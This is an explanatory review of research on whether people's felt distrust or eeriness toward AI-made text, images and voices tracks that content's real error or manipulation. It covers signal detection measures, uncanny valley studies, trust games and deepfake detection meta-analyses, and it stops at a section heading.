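# Does Felt Distrust of AI Content Track Its Actual Error or Risk?

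## What it means for distrust to track error or risk

Felt distrust of AI content is a negative reaction, such as unease, suspicion or eeriness, to text, images, voices or advice that a person knows or suspects came from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It differs from a reasoned judgment that the content is wrong, though the two often occur together. Distrust tracks error if people reliably feel it more strongly towards wrong content than towards correct content, and it tracks risk if they reliably feel it more strongly towards content that manipulates them than towards content that does not.

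Strong distrust can fail to track error or risk. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in the winter of 2024–25, of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. It asked about "hallucinations", or plausible but false outputs, from ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), and included an example of one. A respondent who had apparently not known of the problem wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wondered about giving it up.

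Both respondents' distrust had grown for all the old answers at once, including the correct ones, although the answers themselves had not changed. This may have been a sensible correction, since they had probably overrated the program before. But it didn't help them identify which summaries to throw away.

### Origin, error and manipulation

Unease about AI content might be a response to its AI origin, to factual errors in it, or to manipulation. Any of these can occur without the others. A chatbot can correctly give the boiling point of water at sea level, and a newspaper columnist can misremember the year of an election. A sales assistant, human or machine, can manipulate a worried parent without saying anything false, by quoting only genuine crash statistics and leaving out that the cheaper car seat passed the same tests.

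So a reader who distrusts the chatbot and trusts the columnist is judging by origin, and here trusts the less accurate of the two items.

The difference between error and manipulation has a basis in the theory of testimony. According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Error is a failure of competence and manipulation is a failure of benevolence, and an informant can fail in either way alone. The paper's example is an expert on Japanese prints whom one would generally believe, but less so when she has a print to sell. With an AI system, the relevant intention may belong to whoever set the system up, and the reader may know nothing about that person.

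In practice, people do not keep the three properties apart. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, showed 785 participants in the United States, India and Singapore 30 unlabeled online posts each, and asked after every post whether they believed it, would share it, and thought a computer had made it. For news posts, participants said one of their main reasons for suspecting AI was that the story seemed untrue, so they were using apparent error as a clue to origin. The more strongly participants suspected AI, the less they believed a post or wanted to share it. They also responded better to human-made posts than to AI-made ones, whether the human-made posts were real or fake.

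One of the scores behind that last result, which Shen and colleagues call trustworthiness, is belief minus suspected AI origin, so a post automatically scores lower if it looks AI-made. But human-made posts also led on another score, which adds belief to willingness to share and doesn't subtract suspected AI origin, so the formula isn't the only reason for the preference for human content. Visible faults in the AI posts could also explain it, such as pictures that did not fit their text, which participants often named as a giveaway.

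### Feeling, stated trust and reliance

Felt distrust, stated trust and reliance are also separate things. Felt distrust is the reaction itself, stated trust is the answer to a question such as "How far do you trust this system?", and reliance is acting on the system's advice or adopting its answer. A driver can find a navigation voice grating, say in a survey that it is untrustworthy, and still follow its directions.

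In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of the users reported a significant loss of trust in connection with hallucinations, 20% a minor loss and 49% no change. Only 9% of participants described an emotional reaction such as frustration or worry. People reported losing trust far more often than they described a feeling, but the survey did not ask everyone to rate their feelings, so the 9% is probably too low. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on LLM outputs without checking their accuracy.

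Stated trust can also depend on the stakes. One respondent fully trusted the information where a mistake would not matter, but gave it "more like 70-80%" where it had to be correct. An error could be equally likely in both situations. Extra caution is reasonable when an error would have serious consequences, but it is not evidence that the person can tell a bad answer from a good one.

### Measuring the match

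The usual tools come from signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that psychologists first developed for the study of the senses. To apply it, let a false post be the "signal" and let distrust be the response. A hit is then a false post that the reader distrusts, and a false alarm is a true post that the reader distrusts. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a reader separates false posts from true ones, whatever the reader's general leaning:

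d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 gives zero, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values. A d′ of zero means the reader does no better than chance.

Suppose 40 of 200 AI posts are false. Reader A distrusts 20 of the 40 false posts and 80 of the 160 true ones. Both rates are 0.5, so d′ is 0, and A's distrust separates false posts from true ones no better than a coin toss would. Of the 100 posts A distrusts, 20% are false, which is also the share of false posts in the whole set (the base rate).

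Reader B distrusts 24 of the 40 false posts and 48 of the 160 true ones. The hit rate is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3, so d′ = z(0.6) − z(0.3) ≈ 0.78. B's distrust modestly tracks error, though only 24 of the 72 posts B distrusts (33%) are false.

Now suppose the AI system improves so that only 10 of the 200 posts are false, while B's two rates stay the same. B distrusts 6 of the 10 false posts and 57 of the 190 true ones. Only 6 of those 63 distrusted posts, about 9.5%, are false.

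| Reader and set of posts | False posts distrusted | True posts distrusted | d′ | Share of distrusted posts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40 false of 200 | 20 of 40 | 80 of 160 | 0 | 20% |
| B, 40 false of 200 | 24 of 40 | 48 of 160 | 0.78 | 33% |
| B, 10 false of 200 | 6 of 10 | 57 of 190 | 0.78 | 9.5% |

This is because B is twice as likely to distrust a false post as a true one, so B's distrust doubles the odds that a given post is false. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2 in the original set, but only from 1:19 to 2:19 in the improved one. If B checks every post that feels wrong, B makes two needless checks for each error caught in the original set, and between nine and ten in the improved one.

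A feeling of distrust can thus become less informative as systems improve, even if the person who has it doesn't change. The decline could well be steeper than in the example. If developers remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining errors are the ones a reader is least likely to notice, so the hit rate drops too. B's distrust can still be useful, because nine unnecessary checks are worthwhile if the tenth catches a wrong dose of medicine.

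Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for d′ here. A reader who distrusts nothing is right about 160 of the original 200 posts (80%), while B, who can partly tell which posts deserve distrust, is right about only 136 (68%).

Response bias is a general leaning towards one answer, and it can change without any gain in sensitivity. Suppose B reads an alarming article about AI, becomes warier, and now distrusts 31 of the 40 false posts and 80 of the 160 true ones. B catches seven more errors than before but also rejects 32 more true posts. Sensitivity has hardly changed (d′ is about 0.76) and the share of false posts among those B distrusts has fallen to 28%, although a researcher who counted only the errors caught would report an improvement.

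Readers can become more suspicious without becoming measurably better at telling true from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (a standardised difference of 1.12), but they also leaned towards doubt, making larger errors about true news than about false (0.32). When a story went against a reader's politics, the lean towards doubt grew by 0.78, while the ability to separate true from false showed no significant change. Participants were rating accuracy, mostly of headlines, and not their unease about AI, but a rise in suspicion of AI content could be mistaken for a rise in skill in the same way.

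Calibration is agreement between how much people trust a source and how often it is right. Ryser and colleagues adopt Lee and See's scheme, in which overtrust is more trust than a system merits and undertrust is less. Trust can be well calibrated without being sensitive. Someone who gives each of the 200 original posts an 80% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated overall but cannot pick out any of the false ones. Those ratings would help them decide whether to use the system, but not which of its answers to check.

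Metacognitive sensitivity is how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a person was more confident in one of their right answers, chosen at random, than in one of their wrong answers, with ties counting half. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard scale, on which 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect insight, and a value below 0.5 means that people were more confident when they were wrong. A reader might spot false posts fairly well and still be unable to tell which of those judgments to trust.

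Studies define the signal differently, which can mislead readers. Ivory and colleagues treat human faces and voices as the signal, so a "hit" is calling a real person real. Shen and colleagues treat AI-made content as the signal. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, the signal is true information, so a false alarm is accepting a falsehood. A high d′ for origin does not imply any sensitivity to error. The two could coincide only where the AI-made items are also the false ones.

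### Why a feeling might carry information

One reason to expect a gut reaction to do better than Reader A's coin is that people use their feelings as evidence when they form judgments, an idea psychologists call affect as information. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) describes the 1983 experiment that Schwarz and Gerald Clore used to introduce the idea. They had participants recall a happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rate their satisfaction with life. They told some participants that the odd little room they sat in tended to make people depressed, and others that it tended to make people elated.

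Sad participants who could blame the room for their mood rated their lives about as highly as people in a neutral mood, while those who believed the room should have cheered them up gave their sadness extra weight. The memories were the same in both groups, so people had been using the mood itself as evidence, and they stopped when they had another explanation for it. What participants were told about the room made no such difference when they were happy. Similarly, a frightening message did not change people's attitudes when they attributed their fear to the side effects of a pill.

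Schwarz separates feelings caused by the object being judged from feelings with other causes, such as a bad morning, and argues that people notice a feeling far more readily than its source. He holds that a feeling the object does cause is valid information, but only about the person's own response to that object. If a waxy face in an AI-generated image makes a viewer uneasy, the unease is a sound guide to the waxiness, but it does not show whether the caption under the face is true.

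Ease of reading is a feeling too, and it can mislead. People more often accept a statement such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" when its colour makes it easy to read against the background. Ryser and colleagues point to experiments in which well-structured, fluent LLM answers seemed more trustworthy regardless of their factual accuracy. If a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, a reader's lack of unease is weak evidence that a sentence is true.

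A second reason comes from evolution. Sperber and colleagues propose that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", directed at the risk of being misinformed by others. People gain a great deal from communication, but liars could easily exploit it, so it would hardly have lasted unless listeners could adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people keep half an eye on everyone's path while still enjoying the walk. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust.

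Vigilance applies to both the content and its source. Vigilance towards content is a by-product of understanding. Listeners call up related beliefs to make sense of a sentence, and they become wary when it clashes with those beliefs. This only works if they already know something relevant, so a reader who knows no chemistry will feel no distrust at a wrong melting point. Vigilance towards the source often relies on quick general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite a study in which ratings of how trustworthy a face looked after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that the quick ratings were consistent with the slower ones, but not that either were accurate, and Sperber and colleagues also note that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour.

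The argument may apply only partly to machines. It explains why people should have some useful sense for human deception, which they practise on speakers with faces, motives and reputations to lose. An AI system offers few of those cues, or offers imitations of them. Content-checking should carry over better, because readers can compare a claim with what they already know, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

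Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of experts, had expected to disagree. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to the outcome, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect infants with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Stock pickers fail the first condition because any public sign of a share's future price would already be reflected in the price.

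How a hunch feels cannot replace these conditions. Kahneman and Klein find no subjective marker that separates correct intuitions from mistaken ones, and they consider confidence an unreliable guide. An experienced editor's unease about an AI answer may feel the same as the unease of someone reacting to a typeface.

AI content meets the conditions only in some cases. A programmer who runs suggested code finds out within seconds whether it works, and can learn what bad suggestions look like. Someone who asks about the history of a treaty may never find out whether the answer was right. Feedback is also one-sided, because a person who discards every answer that feels wrong does not learn how many of them were right, and keeps trusting the feeling. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson in this way. Their example is an early twentieth-century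 physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and they kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

Cues can also become outdated, since a sign that revealed last year's systems may be missing from this year's. Rare errors make learning harder too. Kahneman and Klein class spotting bad loans as a low-validity task because so few loans default, and Reader B, with 10 false posts in 200, is in much the same position as a loan officer.

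### The study that would settle it

The ideal study would measure how much the same people distrust each of a series of texts, while varying the actual error or manipulation in them. The fullest design would use eight versions of each text, covering every combination of three properties: AI-made or human-made, true or false, and manipulative or not. The false version would differ from the true one in a single fact, with the same length and polish, and independent checkers would settle the truth beforehand. Manipulation is harder to establish in advance, so the experimenters would have to build it in, for instance by having the writer steer readers towards an option that is worse for them while stating only facts.

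Participants would see no labels of origin, at least at first, and would rate their unease about each item before judging whether it was true, so that the rating did not simply repeat the judgment. The scale would need careful wording, because Schwarz warns that asking people to name a specific emotion leads them to look for its cause, which can eliminate the effect under study. The researchers would then record reliance separately. They would also include a condition with errors as rare as they are in ordinary use, because results from a set in which half the items are false don't directly show how often distrust would be right in ordinary use.

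Most studies measure either how people feel or whether the machine was wrong, but not both. Researchers on the uncanny valley, the discomfort that almost-human figures can cause, measure the feeling closely, but a robot's face can't be true or false. Other experiments study algorithm aversion (preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate) or automation bias (accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself). Researchers in these experiments usually know exactly when the machine was wrong, and they record whether people followed it but seldom how people felt.

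## Studies that measure eeriness and discomfort

Research on the eeriness of artificial figures goes back to a 1970 essay by Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. He proposed that people warm to a robot as it looks more human, until it looks almost human and their warmth abruptly turns to revulsion. The warmth returns only if the robot becomes very hard to tell from a healthy person. Mori called this dip in warmth the uncanny valley.

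### Mori's curve

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation of Mori's essay, plots affinity against human likeness. An industrial robot, which has an arm but no face or legs, is near the origin because people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot is halfway up the first hill. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley, where affinity is negative. It passes for a real hand until someone shakes it and notices its cold, limp, boneless grip. Healthy people are at the second peak.

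Mori thought movement would make the slopes steeper. He described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile turned creepy if it spread at half the proper speed.

Mori conjectured the uncanny valley curve from examples, without collecting ratings. He labeled the vertical axis *shinwakan*, which has no direct English equivalent and has been translated as affinity, familiarity, warmth and likability. Its negative counterpart, *bukimi*, translates more easily as eeriness. Researchers who say they have measured the uncanny valley may therefore have asked people different questions, such as how likable a face is or how eerie it is. Eeriness is closer to felt distrust than likability is.

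### What counts as a valley

In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) argue that a test of the uncanny valley needs at least three levels of human likeness. People must respond more negatively to the almost-human figure than to both a more artificial one and a more human one, so finding that an android is creepy isn't enough. They also warn against using Mori's own examples of corpses and zombies, which would horrify people however human they looked.

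*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) summarises stricter criteria from Lay and colleagues (2016). The figures should cover at least five levels from artificial to human, and people should rate their human likeness independently, so that the experimenters do not assume it. The study should measure eeriness directly. The responses should depart significantly from a straight line, with a dip between 50% and 100% human likeness. Without such rules the argument is circular, because a face's place in the valley is both inferred from its eeriness and used to explain that eeriness.

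The evidence for an uncanny valley is mixed. Kätsyri and colleagues found no consistent support for the simple claim that any progression from artificial to human produces one. But Diel and MacDorman (2021) report in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* that more than two-thirds of studies found the effect.

*Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020) is one of the most careful attempts. In it, 358 participants at six universities in four countries rated photographs of 122 real robots and 60 real people. The ratings showed a clear valley, but it lay nearer the mechanical end of the scale than the human end, outside the range that Lay and colleagues specify. The rating scale also ran from "less friendly; more unpleasant and creepy" to the opposite, so a low score could mean that a participant found a face creepy or merely unfriendly.

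### What the feeling might be a sign of

The cause of eeriness determines whether it could warn people about unreliable content. An old explanation, category conflict, is that a figure is unsettling because the viewer cannot tell whether it is human. If so, eeriness would reflect doubt about the content's origin, and people would still have to check whether the content was true.

Mathur and colleagues tested whether confusion about a face's category causes the dislike. They recorded mouse movements while participants clicked "robot" or "human" for each face, since people who are unsure tend to veer between the buttons. If confusion caused the dislike, the most confusing faces should have been the most disliked, but they were not. Further statistical tests also gave no sign that confusion caused the dislike.

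The perceptual mismatch account has better support, according to Kätsyri and colleagues. It holds that people react to features that do not belong together, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. Eeriness would then be a response to faults in the rendering, which would sometimes be useful. If somebody circulates a video as genuine footage of a mayor taking a bribe, a mismatch between lips and voice is a reason to doubt the footage and the accusation. But if an animated presenter reads out the dosage for a painkiller, the same mismatch has no bearing on whether the dosage is right.

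Other explanations treat eeriness as a defence against disease or death. Mori admitted that he had not thought deeply about the question, but he guessed that the feeling protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses, rather than distant ones such as floods. Later researchers suggested that it helps people avoid infection. A wrong dosage in AI-written text can kill, but this kind of defence would not detect it because the text shows no signs of disease or death.

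Eeriness would be most likely to track risk if it came from "psychopathy avoidance", an evolved aversion to faked emotions and other signs of hostile or manipulative motives. It would then be a rough warning of manipulation. Diel and MacDorman compared this explanation with eight other classes of theory by asking 136 people to rate the eeriness and coldness of ten kinds of image. Some were faces with the eyes and mouth turned upside down, which look grotesque until the whole picture is inverted. Others were similarly altered cats and houses, and diseased body parts.

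The altered cats and houses seemed more uncanny than the normal ones, even though houses have no motives. Psychopathy avoidance predicted five of the nine significant effects, while configural processing predicted eight. Configural processing is the theory that people perceive familiar things as wholes and are disturbed when the parts are arranged wrongly. Diel and MacDorman caution that these totals depend partly on their choice of hypotheses. The experiment counts against psychopathy avoidance as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a false smile can be eerie, because the images differed in shape and not in sincerity.

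*A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports the reaction after a twentieth of a second, which is too short to read a sentence, let alone compare it with what one knows. Eeriness can therefore arise before the content of a message can influence it.

### The investment game

In experiments published in 2015, Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested whether the uncanny valley affects what people do as well as what they say. They used photographs of 80 real robots, from plainly mechanical to almost human, and a smaller set of composed faces that differed mainly in how human they looked. According to *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* in Atlas of Science, participants received a fixed sum of imaginary money for each face and chose how much to send to the robot. They were told that the experimenter would triple whatever they sent, the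 robot would then decide how much to give back, and good results would earn them a real bonus.

Participants entrusted less money to robots in the uncanny valley. This effect was weaker than the one on liking, and the sums also varied with the emotion a face seemed to show. Alipour and colleagues regard this result as perhaps the strongest evidence that the uncanny valley directly reduces trust.

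But it's impossible to say whether the participants were right to hold back. Suppose a player starts with $100 and sends x dollars, and the robot returns a share r of the tripled amount. The player finishes with:

100 − x + 3rx = 100 + x(3r − 1)

Sending money pays only if the robot returns more than one-third of the tripled amount it receives. If the robots in the uncanny valley would have returned half, a player who withheld $40 from one of them lost $20. If they would have returned nothing, withholding the money saved $40. Mathur and Reichling varied the robots' faces but not the share they returned, so the study had no correct answer about which robots deserved the money. Their result shows that an eerie face reduces reliance, and it would have been the same if the eeriest robots had been the most generous.

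### Eeriness and trust across 53 studies

Alipour and colleagues searched seven databases in October 2024 and reviewed 53 studies that measured both an uncanny-valley reaction and trust or something close to it. Forty-one of these studies tested the link between the two. In the other 12, the researchers either failed to produce an uncanny-valley effect or did not properly test its link to trust.

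The reviewers coded 17 of the 41 studies as showing a direct effect on trust, 24 as showing a conditional or indirect effect, and 10 as showing no effect. These numbers add up to more than 41 because ten studies are in both of the first two groups.

| What researchers measured | Studies testing the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness itself | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
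| Related judgments, such as competence or credibility | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions and choices, such as following advice or buying | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 41 | 17 | 24 | 10 |

Studies that measured trust itself found a direct effect most often. Fewer found one for intentions, and only one study in seven found one for judgments such as competence. The groups are small, but the pattern fits the idea that eeriness affects how people feel about a figure more than what they think it can do. The counts don't measure the size of the effects, and the reviewers accepted each team's own interpretation of its results when coding them.

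In individual experiments, eeriness does not always reduce trust. In Dai and MacDorman (2021), 441 people consulted a virtual doctor who appeared as a real person, a cartoon or one of several versions in between. People found the 3D-animated doctor eerier than the cartoon or the real one, but eeriness had no significant effect on how competent they thought the doctor was or whether they intended to follow the advice. A warm bedside manner did make them more willing to follow it. Manner is not necessarily a safer guide than appearance, since a doctor with a warm manner can still give wrong advice.

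Familiarity can also reduce discomfort. Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano had 48 people play a guessing game with a robot that had a deliberately unsettling face. Discomfort fell significantly after the robot introduced itself in a two-minute recording, before the game began. By then, the participants had learned little about how well the robot could play.

People also differ in whether they feel this eeriness at all. Tu and colleagues (2020) had 255 people rate robot faces. Young and middle-aged adults showed an uncanny valley in both liking and trust, while those aged 60 and over trusted the robots more the more human they looked. *Uncanny or Not?* (Waters, 2025) analysed comments from an online forum for autistic people. About a quarter of the 57 contributors described the usual effect, 14% said they were immune to it, and some found real faces more uncanny than artificial ones. The contributors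 had chosen to discuss the subject, and Waters selected their comments for detail, so the percentages do not describe autistic people in general. But someone who finds real faces uncanny could not even use the feeling to tell whether a face is artificial.

The reviewed studies are also weak evidence about behaviour, because 46 of the 53 relied on self-report alone. The other seven used decisions or other behaviour, as the investment game did, but five of them involved only pictures or hypothetical scenarios. In the remaining two, people played with a robot in real time, and the studies assessed the robot's competence. Alipour and colleagues therefore found no study that measured trust objectively in a real interaction.

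### Voices, food and video

Mori wrote about objects that people could see and touch, and the uncanny valley does not always appear elsewhere. Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, played 95 adults the same five passages in three female voices: a human one, IBM's Watson, and the voice of the humanoid robot Sophia. The more human a speaker seemed, the less eerie listeners found her, although the researchers had expected a valley. Three voices are too few to rule out a valley somewhere between them, and speech synthesis has changed a great deal since these were recorded in 2018 and 2019.

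The experiment also shows that trust can change without any change in content. Listeners rated the human voice as more trustworthy than the two synthetic voices, although all three spoke identical words.

The University of Oxford (2024) reported an experiment in which people found AI-generated pictures of food significantly more appetising than photographs of real food when they did not know how the images had been made. When they did know, they tended to find the two kinds equally appealing. Charles Spence, a psychologist who supervised the work, warned that such images could increase cravings and encourage unhealthy eating. If he is right, AI images can pose a risk even when viewers find them pleasant rather than unsettling.

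Eeriness comes closest to tracking real faults in video. Liu, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions*, generated videos that shared a theme, characters and camera layout but had low, medium or high levels of visible glitches, such as distorted objects, jerky movements and muddled storytelling. They use "hallucinations" to mean these glitches, not the false answers that Ryser and colleagues asked about. The 408 participants found the videos with more glitches eerier and less realistic, and reported trusting them less.

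So eeriness did track a real flaw, which was how badly the system had rendered the videos. The evidence linking eeriness to distrust is weaker. Liu and colleagues estimated that link with a structural equation model, which uses questionnaire answers to calculate how strongly one rating predicts another. People who disliked a video for some other reason might have rated it worse on every question, and this alone would make eeriness and distrust correlate. In the model, perceived realism predicted trust more strongly than eeriness did. The researchers did not vary whether the videos conveyed anything false.

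### Faces that no longer look wrong

If eeriness comes from bad rendering, better rendering should remove it. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to create images of fictional people to match 96 photographs of real people. They adjusted general qualities such as blur and brightness so that these would not reveal which images were generated, then asked 110 people which images were real. Participants were right only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and their sensitivity (d′) was −0.50. The researchers estimated that people correctly identified real photographs 62% of the time, but generated images only 20% of the time.

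The team repeated the exercise with celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors, and people could not distinguish the fake images from photographs either. Famous faces should be harder to fake, because viewers know what the person looks like and notice small alterations.

Kramer and colleagues did not ask participants how eerie the faces were, so their study is indirect evidence about eeriness. But finding the generated faces creepy would have given participants a good clue to their origin, and they showed no sign of having such a clue. Still portraits may also be easier to make convincing than moving images of people.

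If these faces stopped seeming eerie, the messages that accompany them would not become more accurate. Relying on eeriness could even mislead viewers. For example, they would distrust a small clinic that explains a vaccine correctly through a cheap, stiff avatar, but not a well-funded fraudster who sells a useless supplement through a flawless one.

### No true and false items to compare

Eeriness can lower trust, and sometimes reliance, but the experiments described so far can't show whether it lowers them more when the content is wrong, because measuring d′ for error requires both true and false items. In the experiments that included a message, such as those with the virtual doctor and the synthetic voices, the researchers studied the effect of the messenger and did not compare accurate messages with inaccurate ones. Larger samples or better eeriness scales would not solve this problem.

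Alipour and colleagues describe a study by Kulms and Kopp (2019) that varied the quality of an agent's advice as well as its appearance. People reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they took its advice depended on how good the advice was, not on the agent's appearance. Kulms and Kopp were not studying eeriness, so their participants may have felt little of it. Still, if they had recorded only trust ratings, as most of the 53 reviewed studies did, they would have concluded that appearance was what mattered.

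## Tests of telling AI-made content from human-made content

Researchers running detection experiments know which items an AI system made, so they can score each judgment as right or wrong, which most eeriness experiments don't allow. They can calculate d′ for how well participants distinguish AI-made items from human-made ones, but not for how well participants detect errors.

### How the test works

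In the standard test, participants look at or listen to a series of items, often half real and half AI-made, and call each one real or fake. Some researchers also ask how confident participants are in each answer. Others show a real item and a fake one side by side and ask which is fake. A general tendency to call things fake can't affect the score in this version, because every pair contains exactly one fake.

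Participants in both versions know there will be fakes. People scrolling through their phones get no such warning, and Ivory and colleagues point to the theory that people take what they see and hear as authentic until something makes them suspicious. The instructions in a detection test make participants suspicious from the start, so the scores probably overstate how many fakes people would notice in daily life.

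*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether people suspect AI when they haven't been warned about it. The researchers showed people 100 portraits, half of them AI-generated, and asked them to rate one quality of each face, such as its symmetry or attractiveness. Only 44 people, about 7%, guessed that any of the faces were artificial. The researchers had screened out AI faces with obvious faults, as a fraudster choosing a profile picture would. Some of the other 610 people may have felt a little uneasy without connecting the feeling to AI.

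### Pooled results

Much of this research concerns deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, recordings or texts that people make to pass as real, usually in order to deceive. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval around the average |
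|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, and every interval includes 50%. Audio has the highest average, but it comes from only eight results, and the interval is so wide that people could be anywhere from poor to very good at telling AI-made audio from human-made audio.

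Diel and colleagues also report a pooled odds ratio of 0.64, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. Average accuracy is still above 50%, probably because it also counts the real items, and people who call most things real get most of those right.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones. Stockner and colleagues conclude that people perform above chance, whereas Diel and colleagues conclude that they perform at chance. The disagreement is about statistical certainty, since the two averages differ by less than one percentage point, and both are low for practical purposes. In experiments where researchers tried to improve detection, accuracy rose to 62.2%.

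Newer research has found similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies found in a search of records from 2025 and 2026, reports that accuracy across text, images and voices varied widely but mostly clustered around chance. The variation matters as much as the average, because an average accuracy of 55% could come from fakes that are all slightly detectable or from a mix of obvious and undetectable ones.

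### The same people judging faces and voices

Ivory and colleagues tested 172 adults aged 18 to 30 on both faces and voices to find out whether some people have a general sense for what is real. Participants first studied labelled examples of real and AI-made content and did a few practice trials with feedback. In the test, they saw 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each and heard 40 recordings once each. Half of the faces came from the image generator Adobe Firefly, and half of the recordings were clones of real speakers made with a tool from the company ElevenLabs.

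| Result | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Real items called real | 74% | 56% |
| AI-made items called real | 43% | 49% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (AUROC) | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Participants at or below chance | 12.8% | 35.5% |

(The paper gives the second and third rows as shares of all trials, so its own figures are half as large.)

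Participants could partly tell real faces from fake ones but were close to guessing on the voices. They leaned towards answering "real" in both tasks, more so for faces, even though they knew that half the items might be fake.

Skill at judging faces barely predicted skill at judging voices. Performance on faces explained about 2% of the variation in performance on voices, and the link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). But a person's average confidence about faces explained 66% of the variation in their average confidence about voices. People who felt sure in one task tended to feel sure in the other, whether or not they were good at it, so a strong conviction that a voice is fake may depend more on the listener's general confidence than on the voice.

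The lack of a correlation in skill between the tasks is less certain than the strong correlation in confidence. Many people scored near chance on the voice task, so the differences between their scores were probably due largely to luck, which wouldn't correlate with skill on another task. A test with voice clones that are easier to detect might show a stronger correlation in skill.

### Confidence in voice judgments

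The AUROC of 0.48 for voices is just below chance, which suggests that participants were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Yet average confidence was slightly higher for right answers about voices (3.83 on a five-point scale) than for wrong ones (3.74). Both results were statistically significant, and Ivory and colleagues do not reconcile them.

Average confidence can be higher for right answers even when AUROC is below 0.5, because averages depend on how far apart the ratings are, while AUROC compares right and wrong answers in pairs and depends only on which rating is higher. Suppose a listener gives all five of her right answers a confidence of 3, and gives her five wrong answers 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. Her average is 3 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones, so she seems to have some insight into when she is right. But a right answer has the higher rating in only 40% of the possible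 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.4. The two ratings of 1 pull down the average for wrong answers, even though she was more confident in the other three than in any of her right answers.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment, though the published averages can't confirm it. The choice of measure makes little practical difference, because a listener could use neither a gap of 0.09 on a five-point scale nor an AUROC of 0.48. For faces, 0.59 is only modestly better than chance.

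### Cues people use and cues that work

After each task, Ivory and colleagues asked participants how much they had relied on each of eight features. When judging voices, people who relied more on inflection (the emphasis and emotion in speech) were more likely to call a voice human but no more accurate. People who listened for breaths between words were more accurate. Relying on inflection may be a habit left over from older synthetic speech, which listeners could recognise by its flat tone.

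For faces, reliance on smooth skin was associated with higher accuracy. Participants reported relying even more on image quality, and nearly as much on whether the eyes looked alive, but neither was significantly related to accuracy. Lifeless eyes are close to what people describe when they call a face uncanny, so this is some evidence against trusting that impression.

The result for smooth skin (p = 0.004) is stronger than the one for breathing (p = 0.016). The researchers tested 16 features against accuracy, and in that many tests, roughly one on average would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Participants also rated their use of each feature only once, at the end, and people do not always know what guided their judgments.

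### Faces that look more real than real ones

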